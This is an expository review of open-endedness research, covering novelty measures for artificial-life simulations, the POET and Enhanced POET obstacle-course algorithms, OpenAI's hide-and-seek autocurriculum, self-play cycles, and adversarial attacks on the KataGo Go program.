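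Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 "Life-like" cellular automata, in which each cell is alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and its number of living neighbours. They ran each rule from 256 random starting grids for 2,048 steps and compared 32 frames from each run. Conway's Game of Life, a famous automaton with very varied behaviour, ranked in the top 5 per cent. This is reassuring, but about 13,000 rules rank that high.

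Embeddings can also help detect a plateau. In one run of Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, the embedding's rate of change levelled off just when the picture seemed to stop changing. Kumar and colleagues did not search for open-ended worlds in Lenia or in Boids, a simulation of flocking, because early experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain in either.

The advantage is that one formula works for any system that produces images. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) describes an art-generating program that uses the same kind of score for its pictures and their text prompts.

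In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) added a second model that takes each Lenia simulation as input and generates the next target in words. They started from nine prompts, such as "a caterpillar", and ran eight rounds from each. Their score is 1 minus the highest similarity, so a higher score means more novelty. When each simulation had to match only the latest target, the score rose by an average of 0.009 between the first and last rounds, from a typical level of about 0.05. When it had to match all the targets so far, the average rise was 0.002, which was within the margin of error. In one of these runs, the second model repeated the word "fragment" in the last four rounds. However, the score measures novelty within each simulation, so it doesn't capture the large visible differences between rounds.

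### What appearance leaves out

The score depends on what the model can represent, which is partly an advantage because a comparison of raw pixels would treat every frame of television static as new. When Kumar and colleagues searched for varied simulations, using CLIP or another vision model, DINOv2, gave results that looked more diverse to people than those of a pixel-based search.

But a vision model's scores can fail to reflect properties that matter to biologists. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested the same 262,144 automata for patterns that multiply and found them in 20,152. Passing this test was almost uncorrelated with the ASAL score (−0.002). A world that fills with copies of one pattern may look repetitive, even though replication is a basic feature of life. However, the test was imprecise, which could hide a real correlation. When Yin reran a sample for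 twice as long, 66 per cent of the rules that had originally failed passed.

Genetic diversity can also be invisible. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026), every living cell has its own small neural network, which it copies with mutations from a neighbour. Settings that increased the diversity of the cells' visible states reduced the diversity of their networks, and vice versa.

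A frozen model also has the limit that Stepney and Hickinbotham described for any fixed measure. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) calls a novelty transformational if it requires a new concept. CLIP cannot acquire that concept, so it may register the novelty as an unusual picture or miss it altogether.

Researchers have tried to compensate by combining methods. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) evolved populations of simulated worlds in which neural networks compete for territory. Each world was scored partly on ecological statistics, such as how much territory each network held, and partly on how visually different it was, as measured by DINOv2. The ecological part compares a world with a fixed-size archive of earlier ones, which drops its oldest entries. A kind of behaviour that is no longer in the archive can therefore count as new again,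 which it could not under the MODES measure of novelty.

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) uses embeddings only to find the human solutions most similar to a program written by an AI agent. A language model then judges how new the program's approach is, because superficial differences alone could place two programs' embeddings far apart.

Even an accurate measure of novelty would not measure ability. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) gives the example of an agent that evolves through an endless series of mazes while its memory keeps growing. The process may score highly for novelty, but the agent can still only solve mazes.

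### Larger worlds in Flow-Lenia

Other researchers still use hand-built measures. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Lenia in which the total amount of matter stays constant and each piece of matter carries its own rules of behaviour. These rules mutate and compete, so they can evolve. The researchers measured evolutionary activity, the size of each simulation's compressed video, and how evenly matter was spread at several scales. Their "AI scientist" is a search program that picks random target values for these measures, finds the earlier simulation that came closest, and alters its settings. When the researchers divided the possible results into bins, the program filled 576 and random search filled 205.

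They then reran 40 varied simulations at six sizes and for seven lengths of time, for a total of 1,680 runs. The largest world was six times as wide as the smallest, and the longest runs lasted 320,000 steps. Activity is a running total that grows whenever a rule increases its share of the matter. It rose quickly at first and much more slowly later, but did not plateau. Larger worlds had more total activity but less per unit of matter. In the longest runs, the smallest worlds ended with an average of 47 different rules and the largest with 182, about four times as many in 36 times the area.

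Some of the measures became less useful as the worlds grew. The coarsest measures of how matter was spread gave almost the same value for every simulation. Compressed video size was also hard to interpret, because disordered movement compresses badly and large stable patterns compress well. Jain and colleagues found a similar fault in a measure of variance, which stayed near its maximum once the grid was full, even when a single species dominated.

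Michel and colleagues looked at the images and found that several of the largest worlds contained coherent patterns bigger than an entire small world. The small worlds seemed to settle within 10,000 to 40,000 steps, but the largest may not have settled even after 320,000, so these patterns could be temporary.

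## POET: obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

In most of the worlds described so far, organisms evolve while the environment stays as the experimenter designed it. POET evolves environments together with the agents that learn to cope with them. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on simulated two-legged robots that learn to cross obstacle courses. The program makes new courses as the walkers improve.

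POET builds on an earlier method in which mazes and maze-solving networks evolved side by side. A maze could reproduce only if some network already solved it, and a network only if it solved some maze. The method discarded any maze just beyond the networks' current ability, so complexity could increase only by drift. POET keeps a course that no walker can finish yet, as long as a walker does well enough on it to suggest that training will help.

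### How the loop works

Each walker has a motor at each hip and knee. A neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units controls the motors. Its 24 inputs include joint positions, speed and ten distance readings of the terrain. At each time step the walker earns

130 Δx − 5 Δθ − 0.00035 τ,

where Δx is the distance it moves forward, Δθ is the change in the angle of its body and τ is the force its motors apply. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. A walker solves a course by reaching the far end with a total score of at least 230, which requires a reasonably efficient gait.

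A short list of numbers sets each course's ground roughness, stump height, gap width, and the height and number of its steps. A run begins with flat ground and one untrained walker. From time to time, POET copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and changes some of the numbers at random to make child courses. For example, a course with gaps up to 2.0 units wide might have a child with gaps up to 2.4. Each child must meet a minimal criterion: the walker due to start on it must score between 50 and 300. This excludes courses that are too hard for the walker to learn from or too easy to teach it much. Among the children that pass, POET gives priority to those that differ most from current and past courses. Each new course gets its own walker, and once the population is full, the oldest course moves to an archive.

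Each walker keeps training on its own course. At each training step, POET tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored well. It also regularly tests every walker on the other courses. If a visiting walker outscores the current one, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces the current walker.

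In one run, the walker on the flat course had learned to move forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of this course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course. After 3,000 iterations of training there, it scored 349, while the crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training.

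Wang and colleagues ran POET three times for up to 25,200 iterations with 20 active courses. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. They called a course extremely challenging if it exceeded set levels for stumps, gaps and roughness at once. The level for gaps was twice that of a standard hard course for the same robot, and the level for roughness was 4.5 times as high. About half of the transfer tests led to a replacement. When they switched transfer off in three further runs, POET solved no extremely challenging courses. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022), Dharna, Hoover and colleagues studied a version of POET for video games and found that transfers between separate branches of the family tree were rare but crucial.

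### What Enhanced POET changed

The original list of numbers can describe only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a second neural network, which takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. At first this network has no hidden units and often produces flat or evenly sloping ground. Mutations change its weights and add units, which can compute functions such as sines and squares, so a slope can gain hills and the hills can gain smaller bumps. In principle, such networks can produce any landscape.

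The new terrain needed a new measure of novelty, because there were no longer any stump heights or gap widths to compare. Enhanced POET compares courses by how they rank the walkers. It runs all current and archived walkers on a course, and raises or lowers extreme scores to fixed limits, so that differences among hopeless walkers or among fully competent ones do not count. It then ranks the walkers and scales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. If walker i has scaled rank r_i on one course and s_i on another, the distance between the courses is

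d = √(Σ_i (r_i − s_i)²).

Suppose five walkers try a flat course and a course with high stumps. Walker E keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| Walker | Flat: score | Flat: scaled rank | Stumps: score | Stumps: scaled rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B | 240 | 0.25 | 90 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 0 |
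| D | 150 | −0.25 | 170 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | 100 | −0.5 | 220 | 0.5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2.5, so the distance is √2.5, or about 1.58. This is the largest possible distance for five walkers, because the two courses rank them in opposite orders. The novelty of a course is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours among the current and archived courses.

If every walker scored 20 points lower on a third course than on the flat one, the ranking would stay the same and the distance between the two courses would be zero. A course that is equally harder for every walker is therefore not novel by this measure. Difficulty rises instead because easy courses stop meeting the minimal criterion as the walkers improve.

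The advantage of the ranking measure is that it uses no information specific to stumps, gaps or even walking. On the old type of terrain, POET found courses as varied and difficult with this measure as with the hand-made one, but it needed 82 per cent more computation.

Enhanced POET also has a stricter transfer test. A visiting walker must beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after a training step. On the old terrain, this reduced the share of transfer tests that led to a replacement from about 50 to 22 per cent. POET still reached the same levels of difficulty with about 80 per cent of the computation, which suggests that many of the earlier replacements were due to lucky scores.

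### Counting courses with ANNECS

To compare the two versions over time, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it meets the minimal criterion when POET tests it against all the walkers produced so far in the run and some walker eventually solves it. Here is an invented log of five courses, with the original limits of 50 and 300 applied to the best score of any earlier walker.

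| Course | Best score when created | Solved later? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 320 | Yes | No, too easy |
| 3 | 30 | No | No, too hard |
| 4 | 90 | Not yet | Not yet |
| 5 | 180 | Yes | Yes |

ANNECS is 2 for this log and will rise to 3 if a walker solves course 4. The total cannot fall, so a plateau appears as a flat line.

Despite its name, ANNECS does not check how different a course is from earlier ones. With the limits used here, a course could count even if an earlier walker had already scored 250 on it, enough to solve it. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds the condition that a language model must rate the new task as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* extends its objection about endless mazes to ANNECS. The count can keep rising as an agent masters one variation after another without learning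 to do anything else, and the same applies to obstacle courses.

### A plateau and a slowdown

Wang and colleagues compared five runs of each version over 60,000 iterations. Enhanced POET kept 40 courses active, and each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. At first the two versions accumulated solved courses at similar rates. The original version's count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count rose almost steadily, slowing slightly after about 30,000 iterations, and was still rising at the end.

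The original version therefore reached a plateau, while the enhanced version only slowed down. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the difficulty of the later courses, which walkers must train on for longer before the courses can reproduce. They do not show the data behind this explanation, but it fits the earlier experiment, in which extremely challenging courses took an average of 2,178 iterations to solve and challenging ones took 638. The straight line may partly reflect the schedule, because Enhanced POET tries to create courses only once every 150 iterations. If it admits a limited number each time, ANNECS can grow only so fast, whatever the terrain.

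They attribute the original version's plateau to its terrain, which allowed only a limited variety of courses. However, the two versions differ in both algorithm and terrain, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. The separate tests on the old terrain give their explanation some support, because neither the new measure of novelty nor the stricter transfer test led to harder or more varied courses. But those tests did not track ANNECS for 60,000 iterations. A full-length run of the enhanced algorithm on the old terrain would have been more informative. If ANNECS had flattened in that run too, the terrain would be the likely cause.

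Wang and colleagues expect even Enhanced POET's curve to flatten eventually, because its world is so simple that it will run out of new courses the robot could physically cross. Hughes and colleagues agree that POET will plateau once its agents can solve all possible terrains. Until then, they consider it open-ended for a human who tries to predict its courses or the walkers' skills. Mutations make the courses novel, but each mutation is small, so knowing a course's ancestors helps the observer predict its features.

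The robot's body limits what it can do, such as how far it can jump, however varied the terrain becomes. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) combines POET with evolving bodies. According to *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey of such work, open-ended design of bodies, controllers and environments is still a collection of emerging ideas.

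### Courses that direct training did not solve

POET would be an inefficient way to train walkers if an ordinary training method could solve the same courses. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15 courses from five runs of Enhanced POET. From each run they took one course solved early, one from the middle and one solved late, choosing the course with the lowest initial score in each case. They trained new walkers directly on these courses, using either POET's own training method or PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also tried both algorithms with a hand-made curriculum that started with flat ground and raised the terrain to its full height in 50 equal steps. They made five attempts at each combination of course, algorithm and training approach, for a total of 300 runs.

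Direct training and the curriculum both solved early courses. They did much worse than POET on the middle courses, although PPO solved some of them, and they solved none of the late ones. The original paper shows a typical way for direct training to fail. At a wide gap, the walker learned to stand still at the edge to avoid the penalty for falling. Its best score in five attempts was 17.9, far below the 230 needed to succeed.

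These results are good evidence that the same training method can achieve more inside POET than alone. They are weaker evidence that POET is better at solving hard courses in general, because POET had already solved every test course, and there may be other courses that PPO can solve and POET cannot. The control runs may also have had slightly less computation than POET. Each got as much simulation time as POET had used on the course, on its direct ancestors and on attempts to transfer walkers into them, but this does not seem to include the training that the transferred walkers had received on other branches.

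### Many specialists or one generalist

The population of walkers in Enhanced POET gained skills as a run continued, but each walker remained a specialist, and none could cross most kinds of terrain. Wang and colleagues took the first 80 courses that one run created and solved, and tested each course's walker on all 80. Walkers generally failed on courses created much later than their own. They also had limited success on courses created earlier, even though these were often easier.

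*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) presents ACCEL, which also evolves courses but trains a single walker on all of them. ACCEL favours courses on which the walker falls furthest short of the score it could achieve. It produced and solved courses about as difficult as POET's, using less than 0.5 per cent as many simulation steps as POET. In tests on unfamiliar courses, its walker succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts at the standard hard course, but in only 12 per cent at extremely challenging ones. Walkers trained by two other single-walker methods succeeded in 1 and 2 per cent of attempts at the extremely challenging courses.

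ACCEL's walkers also had low success rates on six courses modelled on ones that POET had solved. This comparison favours POET, because its walkers had learned one fixed version of each course, while ACCEL's faced a new random version at every attempt. Still, POET's specialists may cross individual courses that a generalist cannot. We can learn little about strategic competence from either method, because the walkers never meet another agent.

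### Walkers whose networks can grow

The walkers' networks might limit progress as well as the terrain, because a network of fixed size may be unable to learn the courses as they become harder. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues tested this in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* (2022) with ATEP, a version of Enhanced POET in which the walkers' networks start small and can gain units and connections. They compared it with ordinary Enhanced POET, whose networks had two hidden layers of either 20 or 40 units each. To save computation, they kept only 20 courses active.

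The smaller fixed network solved far fewer courses than the larger one, which suggests that size mattered. The larger fixed network kept up with ATEP at first, but its ANNECS count grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. The best version of ATEP, which transferred only groups of networks similar in structure to those already on a course, kept a steady rate of growth. A version that replaced a course's entire population of networks slowed slightly.

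Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed networks stagnate because they lack capacity. This is doubtful because, in their own results, the best version of ATEP used the fewest units for most of the experiment. If a network with 80 hidden units was too small for the later courses, a smaller one should have failed as well. ATEP also used a different training method and tested many more candidate networks, and either could explain its advantage. The ability to grow was not enough on its own, since versions of ATEP with random transfer or no transfer performed poorly. With only two runs of each method, some of the differences may also be due to chance. More runs would have needed a lot of computing, as each took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor-hours.

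The results on generality were more encouraging than those for Enhanced POET. Nasir and colleagues tested walkers from each method on 60 courses that the other methods had created. Walkers from the best version of ATEP solved 90 per cent of them. Later walkers also did better than earlier ones on the 80 courses from their own run, including courses they had never seen. Longer training therefore made these walkers more general, at least at crossing rough ground.

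### The hope for AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, one of POET's designers, sees it as a first step towards general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two ways of building such AI. In the manual approach, researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and must then combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead start from simple conditions and learn as much as possible by itself. It would have to design the structure of its neural networks, improve their learning algorithms, and generate suitable environments for them. POET addresses only the last of these tasks, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied.

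His argument rests partly on the history of machine learning. In computer vision, for example, researchers first wrote rules by hand, then designed features by hand and let a program learn how to use them, and finally had systems learn everything from data. Clune expects the design of AI to follow the same course. He also points to biological evolution, a simple process that produced general intelligence. He thinks an AI-generating algorithm is more likely than the manual approach to succeed first, but he is very uncertain about this.

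Evolution proves that such a process can work, but not that it is practical to run on a computer. Clune acknowledges that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", so his proposal depends on finding a much more efficient version. Nobody knows which features of evolution that version must keep. In nature, organisms create opportunities for one another, as gazelles do for cheetahs, and cheetahs for the microbes that live inside them. In POET, a successful walker allows its course to reproduce, but never becomes part of another walker's environment.

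POET does support one step in Clune's argument, that searching directly for an ambitious goal usually fails because the necessary intermediate steps are unpredictable. The microwave oven, for instance, came from radar research, not from attempts to heat food faster. In the control tests, a small-scale example of this, walkers reached the late courses through a branching set of other courses, but not through direct training or along a single planned path.

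The other steps remain largely untested. Clune says that the original obstacle courses were too simple to produce great diversity, and that their simulator could never create a door, a swimming world or a game of chess. He proposes calling a way of describing environments "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment. The networks in Enhanced POET can draw any ground for a walker to cross, but this is a tiny part of that range. Clune also warns that a fully expressive system might have too many possibilities to search.

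*TerraLingua* points out that POET's objective is also fixed, because every walker must complete its course. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) instead keep each environment fixed and evolve the reward functions. They score every policy under every reward.

Clune hopes that general AI will eventually emerge as the solution to one or more of the generated environments. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* objects that the process may instead produce a large population of specialists, as Enhanced POET did. POET trains each walker to do well on a single course, so a walker that can also cross other courses gains no advantage unless it outscores the specialists on those courses.

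## Hide-and-seek and Go: learning from opponents

When agents compete, each is part of its opponents' environment, so what one agent learns can make the task harder for the others. This doesn't happen in POET, where the walkers never meet. Leibo and colleagues see competition as a way round the "problem problem", their name for the work of building enough interesting environments by hand, because the resulting autocurriculum supplies new challenges automatically.

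Competition can also lead agents to discoveries they would not otherwise make. Normally an agent must choose between the best behaviour it knows and untested alternatives. In a contest, an agent that only pursues reward still tries new things, because its opponents keep changing which behaviour is best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation" and argue that it can free an agent from a mediocre solution. But new challenges can stop appearing, either because the players cycle through the same strategies or because they reach a point where none of them can improve.

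### Cycles and equilibria

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play, and each generation trains only against the one before. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| Generation | Move | Score against previous generation | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average against all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
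| 3 | Scissors | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Every generation beats the one before it, so a graph of scores against the previous generation would show only wins. But the average in the last column never changes, and generation 301 plays exactly like generation 1.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the failure by saying that self-play assumes a transitive game. In such a game, every agent v has a rating f(v), and its result against another agent w is

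φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a transitive game, the agent with the higher rating wins, so if each new version beats the last, it also beats every earlier one. Rock-paper-scissors can't have such ratings, because paper would have to rate above rock, rock above scissors and scissors above paper. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents come with losses against others.

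Balduzzi and colleagues tested the usual remedy for cycling, a varied set of opponents, on games in which two players divide limited resources among several contests. Methods that kept a population of agents did much better than plain self-play. But a varied set of opponents can also bring learning to an end. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that faces all three moves equally often scores (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 on average whatever it plays, so it has nothing left to learn. If both players mix the moves equally, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

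Leibo and colleagues expect contests with few possible strategies to approach an equilibrium. According to Murphy, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player games such as chess and Go, where the players' interests are opposed and nothing is hidden, but may oscillate in games such as poker. The proof is of little practical use for Go because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Real programs can also stop well short of equilibrium. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that progress can stall even in a transitive game, because small changes no longer help or because the policy network cannot represent anything better.

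### The game of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, describes the best-known autocurriculum in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

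After that, each hider earns 1 point for every step in which no hider is visible to a seeker, and loses 1 point for every other step. Each seeker gets the opposite score. For example, if the hiders stay out of sight for 100 of the remaining 144 steps, each hider scores 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker scores −56. Agents receive a penalty for straying too far from the arena, but no points for touching a box or a ramp. All agents share one policy network, which learns by self-play.

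Six phases followed.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Approximate episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, as a shelter | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million |
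| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later |

Each strategy from the second onwards counters the one before it, as the autocurriculum argument predicts. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last, so box surfing surprised them. A quirk of the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could grab the box and move with it. If the simulator had prevented this, the sequence would probably have ended after four phases.

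Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly and again saw running and chasing and fort building. They say that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original experiment. But the original figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, so the real difference is much larger and the two set-ups are hard to compare.

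### Larger batches and more varied worlds

How far the agents got depended on scale. The batch size is the amount of experience that training uses for each update of the network. With the default batch of 64,000 short chunks of play, agents reached ramp defence in 34 hours and 132 million episodes, somewhat more than the table's approximate figure. Halving the batch barely changed the number of episodes they needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged.

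Progress also depended on the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training. When Baker and colleagues let it see only what the agent could see, instead of the whole arena, the agents did not get past ramp use on the same computing budget. A plateau at phase three caused by the training method could therefore have been mistaken for the limit of the game. But these tests measured only whether a run reached the third or fourth phase, so they give no evidence that a still larger run would produce a seventh.

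Less varied worlds also produced fewer phases.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In some of the worlds with two phases, hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields instead of building shelters. Baker and colleagues conclude that randomness helps new strategies emerge. But the walls seem to matter most, since smaller teams and standard boxes did not reduce the number of phases as long as the walls remained. Removing the walls both makes the world less varied and takes away something to hide behind and build against, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

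Baker and colleagues call the game's strategy space "inherently bounded" and think it unlikely to go beyond six phases. This is a judgement about the game's design, and they had already been wrong once about where the sequence would end. The reward could not settle the question either. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. A flat reward would be equally ambiguous, because both teams could have stopped learning or be improving at the same rate.

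Changing the rules did produce new behaviour. In one variant, seekers tried to eat food scattered across the arena and hiders tried to protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build large forts around the food, but the hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in with boxes.

### Five tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything of wider use by training them further on each of five new tasks. They compared the results with those of agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained alone, earning rewards for reaching situations they had rarely encountered.

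| Task | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the agents that had explored alone |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower |

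The last result is the most awkward, because the hiders had practised building shelters most visibly. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused, and that the gains came from reusing ways of representing objects and space.

They also tested agents from each of the six phases, a more direct test of whether longer training made the agents more general. On the task of locking a box and returning, scores rose with every phase, and agents from the sixth did 20 per cent better than those from the first. Agents from the first phase were very good at counting boxes, but later ones lost the ability. On the two construction tasks, the phase made little difference, and agents that had never used a tool did about as well as those that had. Longer training therefore improved navigation and memory but did not make the agents more general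 in every respect.

Even this was a fairly easy test of generality, because the tasks used the same kinds of object and the same actions as the game. Without further training, the agents also coped with hide-and-seek games that had a few more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training. DeepMind later tried to make agents more broadly competent by training them on a great many games, including multi-agent ones, in a world called XLand.

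The evidence on strategic competence is also mixed. Teams divided their work, and teams of three hiders locked 36 per cent more boxes than a lone hider when defending against surfing. Locking the ramps before the seekers can move could be foresight, but it could equally be a habit formed over millions of games in which loose ramps led to defeat. None of the tests distinguishes the two.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

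Go has a much larger space of strategies than hide-and-seek, and Leibo and colleagues thought that self-play in Go did seem to keep generating innovations. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human players study, then abandoned some of them for new variations. The chess openings that AlphaZero played most often also changed during training. This forgetting seemed harmless, presumably because the programs had found better strategies.

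Go should also have relatively few cycles at high levels of play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture a game as a spinning top, in which height stands for strength and width for the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. On this account, play becomes more transitive near the top, so the strongest programs should beat nearly every opponent that weaker players beat.

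In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by searching possible continuations with a neural network. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see or change its weights.

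Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary learned to form a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it, and then surround KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger and lost it. In a typical defeat, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the problem only one move before the capture.

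The adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Raising KataGo's search to 10 million steps, about 2,400 times as many, only reduced this to 72 per cent. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

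The adversary plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, a program far above human strength. Because KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. More than 15,000 GPU-days of self-play training made KataGo very strong against opponents that play much as it does, but not equally good at countering one that plays differently.

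### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. A later KataGo, with more than twice as much of the special training, still lost 65 per cent of games at the same level of search to a new adversary that used the ring. Another adversary found a different weakness and won 91 per cent of games at 512 search steps. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

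The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, so the training did not simply cycle through the same strategies. But the last adversary still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 steps, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096.

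All the adversaries in the arms race exploited a ring. They varied its size, its position and the stones inside it, but humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer made the same point about the separate adversary. The race kept producing successful attacks, but they were variations on one idea, whereas most phases of hide-and-seek introduced a new one. Nine rounds may also be too few. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

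The third defence tested an explanation suggested by a commenter on *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's type of network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The commenter suggested that such a network learns a shortcut that works for almost every group of stones, and sees too few rings in training to correct it. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary that used the ring. The type of network is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though a shortage of examples remains plausible. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program has little reason to explore when its opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning. For example, if both sides misjudge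 rings, neither exploits the other's mistake.

### Does self-play keep finding new strategies?

Recent experiments suggest that self-play can keep making agents more robust while producing less and less novelty. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, they evolved a program to beat the champions of all earlier rounds, using a language model to propose changes.

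Programs that had evolved against a single opponent beat or tied with only 28 per cent of human-written programs on average. Over many rounds of self-play, the champions did steadily better against human-written programs they had not evolved against. Their behaviour also changed less from round to round, and champions from 96 separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. The change slows partly because each new champion is a smaller share of the opponents, falling from one in ten in the tenth round to one in a hundred in the hundredth. The fitted curve is logarithmic, so complete convergence would take exponentially many rounds, which makes this a slowdown rather than a plateau.

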